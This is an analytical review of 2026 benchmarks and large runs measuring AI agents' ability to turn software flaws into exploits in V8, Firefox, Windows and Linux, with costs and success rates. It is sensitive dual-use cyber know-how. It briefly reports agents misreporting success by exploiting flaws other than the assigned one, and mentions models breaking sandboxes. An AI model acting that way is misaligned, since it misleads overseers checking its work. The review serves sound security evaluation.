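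Mythos Preview had exploited 127 flaws after two hours and 204 after six, and its total was still rising. Opus 4.6 gained little from the extra time, going from 15 flaws after two hours to 16 after six, with nearly all of them exploited in the first half hour. Mythos Preview's two-hour total was 30 lower than in the main test, perhaps because it used its time differently when it had more.

Across all these runs, at least one model exploited 239 of the 898 flaws (27%). Mythos Preview missed 35 of those 239 in its six-hour run.

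Nobody knows how many of the other 659 flaws an agent could exploit. Some of the kernel flaws are certainly exploitable, because they come from a Google reward scheme in which researchers had already submitted working exploits. Many others come from automatic testing tools that report crashes, some of which may never give an attacker control. In V8, agents did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by automatic testing. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report more serious flaws.

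When an agent fails, either the agent was too weak or the task was impossible, and Dullien's theory implies that testers can rarely prove which. If 60% of the flaws were exploitable, a model that scored 42% would have solved 70% of the tasks that could be solved.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In September 2026, OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored 30.4%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that in November GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had scored 32.1%.

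These scores probably come from runs with defences off, although neither report gives the setting. The best evidence is OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, a few weeks before the Astra results. It describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym partly because more protections, such as V8's sandbox, stay on. If the setting stayed the same, the figure to compare with Astra's 42.4% is Mythos Preview's 17.5% with defences off, not its 5.0% with them on.

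Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed the test. It used 869 of the tasks, cut off internet access completely, and limited how much text a model could process instead of how long it could run. Such changes can affect scores as much as a new model does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original test, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95% for the same model in June. Forkast reports 33.7% for GPT-5.6 in July with a six-hour limit, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score in September with no time limit.

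Comparisons within one report are safer. In OpenAI's September figures, GPT-6 Astra exploited 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol. But limits can distort even these comparisons. On OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI says it reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score on that test is about seven times Sol's lower score, but only a little over three times the higher one.

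The September and November scores therefore show that models became much better at exploiting known flaws, but not whether defences still stop most of their exploits. The nearest evidence is a single case in which OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. After 29 hours, it had a working exploit for a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release, so the defences missing from the first version delayed the model but did not stop it. Those 12 hours could represent a great deal of computing, however, because up to 64 agents were working in parallel.

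### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

Heelan's January 2026 experiment tested defences on a single flaw in the small JavaScript engine QuickJS. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw. Heelan set six tasks of increasing difficulty that combined different defences and goals. In some, the agent had to open a command shell, write a file or connect to an outside server. Some also prohibited fixed addresses or started with memory in an unknown arrangement.

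A program could check each result because QuickJS had no normal way to do these things in this set-up. If it made a network connection, for example, the exploit must have worked.

The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks and Opus 4.5 completed four. Most took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A run of that length cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

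GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens for the hardest task, which had all the main defences switched on. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the full cost was closer to $150.

Defences made exploits more expensive in Heelan's experiment and eliminated most of them in ExploitGym. These results are compatible because Heelan could keep raising the budget, while Wang and colleagues limited theirs to two hours. The flaw Heelan tested also let both models read and change the program's memory at will, but many of the flaws in ExploitGym may give much less control.

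Heelan concludes that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. This requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. Exploit development meets both conditions, and in the experiment Heelan's budget ran out before the models stopped finding solutions.

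The six-hour runs in ExploitGym support this claim only for strong models. Tripling the time gave Mythos Preview 77 more exploits but Opus 4.6 only one more. Heelan does say that a model needs a certain level of skill before extra spending helps, and that level seems to rise with the difficulty of the target. Opus 4.5 could exploit QuickJS, but the newer Opus 4.6 exploited only two of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws, even with the defences off.

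A buyer can also pay for a second model. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview had missed, for a combined total of 186.

Heelan, an expert, chose the target, designed the tasks and wrote the checks. The experiment shows that an agent can do much of the work of writing an exploit, but not that a group with money and no experts could have run the project.

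This experiment gives less support to the claim about breaking into networks, because a wrong move inside a network can end the whole operation. Heelan suggested watching for companies that sell agents that can maintain live computer systems unaided, because that work carries a similar risk of irreversible mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's Zero Energy network, although nobody was responding to the alerts.

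Heelan also asked AI companies to use billions of tokens on targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish the number of exploits produced, even if it was zero.

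## From patch to crash to exploit in Firefox and Windows

In June 2026 Anthropic published the kind of exploit counts Heelan had asked for, covering Firefox and Windows, but only for flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had already fixed. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an agent could work out from the patch how to crash the unpatched version, and whether it could then use that crash to take control.

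Patches have always helped attackers, but working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

### Crashes and exploits in Firefox

The Firefox test used 18 patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the agent got the code change, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the patch. It did not get Mozilla's test for the patch, which might have shown how to trigger the flaw. Each of six Claude models had three runs per flaw, with up to three million tokens per run.

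Both copies of the engine included AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it detects a memory error. This made the first step easier, because an error that might pass unnoticed in ordinary Firefox caused a crash. A crash counted only if the repaired copy did not crash on the same input.

For the second step, the agent started from its model's fastest crash and had three more runs. It had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot reach, again only on the vulnerable copy.

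| Target | Model | Crashes | Exploits | Share of crashes turned into exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine (18 patches) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 (78%) | 8 | 57% |
| Firefox engine (18 patches) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (61%) | 2 | 18% |
| Windows kernel (21 patches) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 (86%) | 8 | 44% |
| Windows kernel (21 patches) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (71%) | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's publicly available models had improved quickly at producing crashes. Opus 4.5 crashed the engine with two of the 18 flaws, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8. The models had improved much less at producing exploits, going from none to two.

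Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 crashes within 40 minutes. The last took about three hours. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready after roughly 12 hours. These times use the fastest of three runs for each flaw and assume that an attacker works on all the flaws at once, so 12 hours is how long the slowest exploit took, not the total computing time.

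Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and for these patches the median gap was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have produced its first exploit 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out. But an attacker watching Mozilla's code would first have to identify which of the many changes fixed a security flaw, and Mythos Preview was given that information in the test.

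### Full control of Windows without source code

Microsoft does not publish the source code of the Windows kernel, so the agents had to work from compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each flaw could let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine.

The agents still had a lot of help. They received the old and new versions of the program, Microsoft's public list of function names, and its advisory on each flaw. They also received a list of the functions that had changed and the output of a *decompiler*, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from machine code. They could practise on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, set up so that a memory error caused an immediate crash.

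Mythos Preview produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 in less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200, or roughly $120 per crash. The eight full escalations cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each, which is about 16 times the cost of a crash.

Opus 4.8 got well beyond a crash in several runs. It could read and write kernel memory and leak an address, but it never combined these primitives into full control. The gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. If the eight escalations had been randomly distributed among the models' 33 crashes, the probability of Opus 4.8 getting none would have been about 1 in 300.

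### The cost of missing source code

Both models triggered crashes with a slightly larger share of the Windows flaws than of the Firefox flaws, even though they had no source code for Windows. The Windows work took longer, however. Mythos Preview needed about two and a half times as long to produce its first crash and twice as long for the whole set. These times exclude the roughly two hours spent preparing the decompiler output and the lists of changes.

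Mythos Preview turned 57% of its 14 Firefox crashes and 44% of its 18 Windows crashes into exploits, but with so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The lack of Windows source code therefore seems to have slowed the work and perhaps prevented a few exploits.

Even that conclusion is shaky, because the two tests differed in other ways. The Windows agents had an advisory that named the type of flaw, while the Firefox agents had no description. Going from crash to exploit was probably harder in Windows, where the agent had to get past the kernel's defences and take over the whole machine. In Firefox, it only had to run code in the JavaScript engine, which was running outside the browser. A fair test would give agents the same flaws with and without the source code.

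Windows looked much harder to crash in KEX-bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 5 of 20 tasks without a proof of concept. In Anthropic's test, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 flaws. Sonnet had three runs per flaw instead of one, and the set-up that turned memory errors into immediate crashes probably helped too.

These results apply to flaws that have a patch. The agent can use the list of changed functions to decide where to look, which helps more when the code is hard to read. An agent searching the Windows kernel for an unknown flaw would have no such list, so the lack of source code could be a much bigger obstacle.

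### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's advisories rate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. They rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and with five of the other seven, so the ratings did not predict which flaws it could use to crash Windows.

The ratings may still have helped predict full exploits. Xiao and colleagues say that one escalation used a flaw rated "unlikely" but do not give the ratings for the other seven. If Mythos Preview escalated only through flaws that it could also use to crash Windows, at most five of the eight escalations came from the higher-rated flaws and at least three came from the 14 lower-rated ones. The success rate would then be at most 71% for the higher-rated flaws and at least 21% for the others.

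A 21% chance is still high for a flaw that a company might put off patching. Microsoft's service for managing updates typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues say Mythos Preview would have finished all eight escalations before any device received the update. They suggest Microsoft may need to recalibrate its ratings, which assume human attackers.

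### What 50 repeated trials show

In the crash counts, a model gets credit for a flaw if any of its three runs works, which can hide how often a single run fails. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran three models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview reached a crash every time on seven flaws. Opus 4.8 did so on only one, although it had crashed the engine with 11 flaws when given three runs at each. Fifty successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least 94%.

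Consistency matters when a security engineer has time for only one run before deciding whether a patch is urgent. If Opus 4.8 fails to crash the program in that run, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the patch can wait. A single failure by Mythos Preview is better evidence that a flaw is hard to trigger, but it isn't proof, because the model was less consistent on the other 11 flaws.

For an attacker with a private copy to practise on, consistency mainly saves time and money. The 50 trials measured only how often the agent could produce a crash, so they don't show how reliable a finished exploit would be on a real target, where the attacker may have only one try.

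### Two easy flaws in the Firefox 147 test

Anthropic had already tested exploitation on an older version of Firefox. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes giving each model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. Each model had five runs per category, or 250 in total. In each run, the instructions named one category as the starting point, but the model could examine all the crashes and choose which to exploit.

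A run earned half credit for partial control, such as setting values in the processor's registers, and full credit for running code that copied a secret file. The percentages below come from *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Partial control or better | Full code execution | Partial or better, without the two easiest flaws | Full, without the two easiest flaws |
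|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | About 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | About 0% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs used the same two flaws, whichever category they started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those flaws and repeated the test, full code execution fell from 72.4% of runs to 4.4%. The 72.4% therefore mostly measures how reliably the model could pick out and exploit two especially easy flaws, and is weak evidence of how well it could exploit the rest of the 50 categories.

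Mythos Preview, the strongest model of April 2026, gained at least partial control about as often without the easy flaws as with them. Among the runs where it did, it went on to full control in 86% with the easy flaws but only 5% without them.

Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two easy flaws. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the flaws as promising but could not turn them into primitives. With those flaws gone, it explored the other flaws more deeply.

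flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a scathing blog post from April, argues that the drop to 4.4% leaves Mythos Preview indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. That goes too far. Without the easy flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of its runs and Sonnet in 12.0%. The post also dismisses Mythos Preview's advantage as mechanical follow-through on flaws that Sonnet could identify too. But the work between a promising flaw and full control is what stopped most models in ExploitBench.

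The June experiment answers part of the criticism, since Mythos Preview exploited eight different flaws. In April it had used only four, perhaps because it could keep returning to the easiest ones. In June, each flaw had its own runs. The two sets of flaws may overlap, because Mozilla fixed the Firefox 147 flaws in version 148, and 15 of the 18 patches also came from that version. Even if both easy flaws were in the June set, Mythos Preview exploited at least six others.

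Later models did better on the version that includes the easy flaws. In June, Anthropic reported full code execution in 88.4% of runs for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8 with the same harness. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely full control. Anthropic later reported 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of runs and full control in 52.4%, so going from partial to full control was still the harder step for it.

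A score of 98.0% leaves almost no room to measure progress by Mythos 5.2, whose release Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered in November. The higher scores also don't show that the newer models could exploit more flaws, since a model could raise its score by exploiting the same two flaws more reliably.

### The missing browser sandbox

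Like ExploitGym's V8 tests, both Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so the agents did not have to escape a process sandbox.

The sandbox does not always stop these models. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla's AI-assisted search with Mythos Preview and other models found several ways out of it. Other attempts failed because of a change Mozilla had made to Firefox's design years earlier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This example shows that a complete attack was possible at least once, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the 72.4%.

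### A developer testing its own model

Anthropic chose the flaws, built the harnesses, checked the results and had a commercial interest in them. It compared only its own models in both the April and June tests. But it also published the result that most weakens its 72.4% figure, and flyingpenguin's main criticism relies on that result.

The checks are fairly strong. They test for a random secret or for which account is in use, so a model can't pass just by claiming success. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt each exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, and a language model reviewed the runs for cheating.

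Their conclusions are less careful. They write that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. But Mythos Preview gained full control of Windows through 8 of 21 flaws from two months of patches, for $15,700, and the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Specialists had also prepared the tools and test machines, so the experiment didn't show what a person without expertise could do.

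In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen other tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It left out the patch experiment, partly because nobody knows how many of those flaws any attacker could exploit. The rates at which models turn crashes into exploits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Mythos Preview exploited eight of its 14 Firefox crashes, and those eight may be the only ones that came from exploitable flaws.

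Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos Preview on Firefox 147, but the UK AI Security Institute found that the two models performed about equally on its own cyber tests. The institute used different tasks, so both results can be right, and the gain on Firefox may not extend to other cyber tasks.

The outside tests also have ties to the AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI helped develop ExploitGym. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that both companies gave the ExploitBench team free use of their models, though the team says it did all the analysis independently.

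The Windows results have the least outside support. ExploitBench and ExploitGym do not include Windows, and KEX-bench, which does, did not test Mythos Preview.

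## Large AI runs against up-to-date software

In ExploitGym and Anthropic's patch experiment, agents worked on flaws that somebody else had already found. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI each published results on current software, where the agents had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. A working exploit proves that an attack is possible, and a large run also shows how many attempts succeeded and how much the run cost. Such a run rarely gives a success rate, because whoever runs it picks the target and may not publish the failures.

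### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

In mid-October, OpenAI had its agents find and exploit flaws in the latest Linux kernel. The target machines ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux with the standard defences on, and each exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* says one group of agents first picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, which make up about 7% of the code, or 2.8 million lines according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. A second group searched those parts and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

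| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 | 68% |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | 81% |

The last row is lower because some exploits turned out to use the same flaw, not because any failed. The agents also wrote 291 proofs of concept that leaked information without giving control.

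They could not reproduce 584 of the findings. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes just 3% of these to incorrect analysis. The rest may include real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger on the test machines.

The 68% in the third row is not directly comparable with the kernel results in ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the flaws with defences off. OpenAI's agents had already narrowed the search to code that an ordinary user can reach, and they tried to exploit only the most promising findings. ExploitGym's testers chose the flaws in advance, and some of those may not be exploitable. OpenAI's run is still strong evidence that a Linux distribution's standard defences no longer stop the best models from exploiting large numbers of kernel flaws.

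The whole run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges for its models, or $1,279 per distinct flaw. ENTER.CO reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per exploit therefore fell by almost 60% in three months. OpenAI did not name the October model at first, and TechRadar thought the write-up read like guerrilla marketing for it. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November.

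The $1,279 is an average over a very large batch, and it excludes the salaries of the people who built the system and checked its results. OpenAI compared it with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a Linux exploit of this kind, and put the hypothetical value of all 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. But those contests buy only a handful of exploits, and nobody would pay the same price for each of several hundred.

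A smaller run gives a better idea of the effect of extra hardening. OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's reward scheme for exploits against a hardened kernel that exposes less code to ordinary users. In 112 hours, the system produced 21 exploits that gave full control. They cost $32,936 in total, or about $1,570 each, only a little more than on the ordinary desktop system. Google had accepted 26 exploits for previously unknown flaws of this kind in 2026, so the agents produced nearly as many in under five days, although Google had not judged theirs. The hardened kernel may well have fewer usable flaws, but the totals of 21 here and 948 on the desktop system can't show how many fewer, because OpenAI spent only about 1/37 as much on the hardened kernel.

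The agents went beyond published methods. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted ten techniques that were new to them and to outside specialists in kernel exploitation. Five of the ten change the kernel's data without redirecting execution, so control-flow protection does not prevent them. One of the researchers Ptacek consulted thought that not knowing unpublished techniques might hold models back, but that matters less if a model can work out techniques for itself. Attackers who keep their methods secret may already know some of the ten.

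All these exploits require an account on the machine, so an intruder would first have to get in another way, such as through a stolen password or a flaw in a web application.

### What people still did

OpenAI's researchers chose the target and designed the stages. They also review every exploit, proposed patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but people reviewed them and found that 20 had gained full control through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was assigned. Those exploits worked, but repairing the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

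The switching rate of one in ten is lower than in ExploitGym, where about three in ten of the secrets captured by Claude Mythos Preview and four in ten of those captured by GPT-5.5 came through another flaw. The models differed, and ExploitGym also used old software versions, in which an agent can switch flaws more easily.

People also had to decide what to report first, and at the Linux community's suggestion, OpenAI began with the most serious flaws. By the time its analysis ended, ten days after the run began, maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel and prepared patches for another 43. A further 299 were under public discussion, and the three groups together made up 43% of the total. Other people had probably reported some of these flaws to the maintainers, which would mean that other searches, and perhaps attackers, can find the same ones.

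Maintainers were already struggling with the volume of reports. In September, Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* described a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows about 500 vulnerabilities for version 6.9 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. OpenAI's single run found about half as many as the slide shows for 7.2. ITPro quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing in November that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

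### Anthropic's five attack chains

Anthropic's October account of an unreleased Claude model covers five products. In *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Kumari describes what each attack achieved.

| Target | What the attack achieved | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | A web page started another program on the computer as soon as it loaded | Memory corruption in V8, joined to further flaws |
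| Safari | A web page read cookies, browsing history and other sites' data, and sent requests in the user's name | Unclear |
| Android, on a Pixel 9 | Someone holding a locked phone could copy photos and other personal data from it | Probably logic flaws |
| Windows | An outsider could crash the machine with certain web requests | Unclear |
| Linux | Someone without a login could run commands with full control | A race, joined to other flaws |

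Only the Chrome chain clearly relied on memory corruption. The Linux chain used a race condition, which in a kernel often corrupts memory but can also let a request bypass a check. The Safari attack broke the rule that one website may not read another's data, which either a logic flaw or memory corruption could do. Claude bypassed the Android lock screen by combining weaknesses in separate components. This looks most like a logic flaw, because the phone allowed actions that should have required unlocking it.

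The five results also differ greatly in strength. In Windows, Claude could only stop the machine from working. In Chrome, it went from a web page to running a program outside the browser, on a standard installation and without a click from the user. To do this, it had to get past V8's internal sandbox and then the browser's own sandbox. ExploitBench and ExploitGym stop well before that point.

The Chrome chain came from a wider search. Google assigned 62 CVE numbers to the flaws Anthropic reported and had fixed them all by Chrome 156. Of these, 21 could give an attacker control of the process that displays web pages, and 13 could let an attacker escape the sandbox around that process. An attacker needs one of each, so finding many of both makes a complete chain much more likely.

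In April, Anthropic had already described an exploit by Mythos Preview that gave a remote attacker without a login full control of a server running FreeBSD, an operating system related to Linux. The October results extend this to products that billions of people use.

The five chains Anthropic published aren't enough to calculate a success rate, because they could have come from five attempts or five hundred.

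### GLM 5.3 against six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August and that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks against six successive Firefox releases. In each attack, the victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

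Like Anthropic's June test, the experiment used the time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's source code and reaching users. But GLM 5.3 had to attack the complete browser, and nobody told it which changes were security fixes, which Mozilla labels as ordinary improvements. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the model got the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything public up to the release date. After one instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, it worked without help.

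It succeeded against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The computing for a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version.

That price leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. It spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 per version, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. Such an attacker would still need to build something similar first, though not necessarily at the same cost. No company that hosted the model blocked the work, but the researchers had told the model it was a security exercise.

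The six successes are not independent results either. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw addressed by a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had reported, and GLM 5.3 found the same second flaw in each attempt. Without it, the model had only limited control inside the browser and could not read files. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect similar attacks to be harder from then on.

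Anthropic had seen something similar in its own tests of GLM 5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model, working with Anthropic's researchers, chained several new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into an attack that read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, but Epoch AI's result makes its claim more credible.

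### Why the same method failed on Chrome

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on runs against Chrome but did not produce a comparable attack. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, because a run with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

GLM 5.3 seems to have the skill to exploit Chrome's engine. On ExploitBench, which gives the model the patch, Anthropic found that GLM 5.3 ran code in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, also chained two known Chrome flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. But in both cases somebody had told the model which flaws to use. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to pick a useful fix from everything Google had published and then find whatever else the attack required.

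Chance may explain much of the difference between Firefox and Chrome. In the most recent versions of Firefox, one unreported flaw happened to give GLM 5.3 access to files, and the model could use it repeatedly. If Chrome had no equally convenient flaw, or had one that GLM 5.3 never found, the model would have failed there even with the same skill. Chance can't explain the whole difference, because the attacks on earlier Firefox versions apparently did not need the unreported flaw.

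V8's internal sandbox is another likely reason, since it stopped most of the models that reached it in ExploitBench. The set-up may also have suited Firefox better. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the model a known bypass for one layer of Chrome at a time and see which bypass made the attack work.

Mozilla's response relies on attackers needing a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla plans to stagger its fixes so that flaws in both layers are not public at the same time. It has also moved to weekly releases and has gone back to keeping the tests for a fix secret until the fix ships, because a test can reveal how the flaw works.

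Staggering would make an attacker find the second flaw unaided. GLM 5.3 had already done so on the most recent Firefox versions, so staggering would not have stopped those attacks. Shorter gaps between releases would help more, but the releases are a week apart and GLM 5.3's fastest attack took half a day.

### A defence in Firefox that held

Companies rarely describe what their models failed to break. Mozilla did in May, after using Mythos Preview and other models to search Firefox for flaws.

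Firefox displays websites in sandboxed processes, while a more privileged *parent process* manages the browser. Parts of the parent process are written in JavaScript, where many objects take their default behaviour from a shared template called a *prototype*. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by getting the parent process to alter a prototype, which changed how its other code behaved. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the developers then froze prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. When they later read the logs of the AI search, they saw many attempts to escape this way that the frozen prototypes had blocked.

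This is good evidence that the change works, because the models repeatedly tried this route without being told to. But the evidence covers only one route, and Mozilla doesn't report the number of attempts.

The models did find other ways out of the sandbox, and Mozilla published several of them. In those searches, the model could assume that it already controlled the sandboxed process, and could even rewrite Firefox's code there. To use any of these escapes, an attacker would first have to take control of that process.

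Mozilla also doesn't usually build an exploit to check whether a flaw is exploitable. It rates a flaw as high severity based on the kind of crash it causes, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for Firefox 150, of which 180 were rated high severity. These counts are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 948 flaws, each of which came with a working exploit.

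CVE counts are no better for comparing such searches. Mozilla used to group the flaws its own staff found, and in Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVE numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds, and that software makers need not assign CVE numbers to such flaws. Google's 62 numbers for Chrome and Mozilla's three therefore don't show which search was larger.

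Mozilla's other statements are less encouraging about defences in general. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April, the Firefox team wrote that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. This is compatible with the blocked escapes, because freezing the templates removed a whole group of flaws, leaving none of that kind for any model to find.

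Repairing flaws one at a time has not had the same effect. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox even after months of searching with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Mozilla has since repaired them.

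## What AI adds for experts and for novices

Specialists built the systems behind the OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI runs, so the results don't show how far other people would get with the same models. To find that out, researchers measure uplift, the gain from working with AI.

An ideal trial would recruit people of known skill, from beginners to professional exploit developers, and assign each at random to work with or without AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may have been better at the work to begin with. Everyone would get the same time on flaws from each of the four classes, and a program would check the exploits wherever possible. To reliably detect that novices gain 20 percentage points more than experts, the trial would need about 800 people for a single class of flaw if each person attempted one flaw.

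### Trials and contests with human participants

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much AI helps people develop exploits for each class of flaw separately. The closest is a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people attempted three attack chains, with tasks that included taking over operating systems and finding and exploiting flaws. The participants ranged from novices to technical people below the level of expert hackers. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

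AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 39 people and the margin of error on each increase was roughly 20 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gained more. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy task.

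Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly helped them get started and stay motivated.

RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models running as agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours.

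The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. But no novices took part in this retest, so it is only an inference that anyone who can install the agent could do the same. Nobody was defending the targets, either. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what an earlier model had done to the target.

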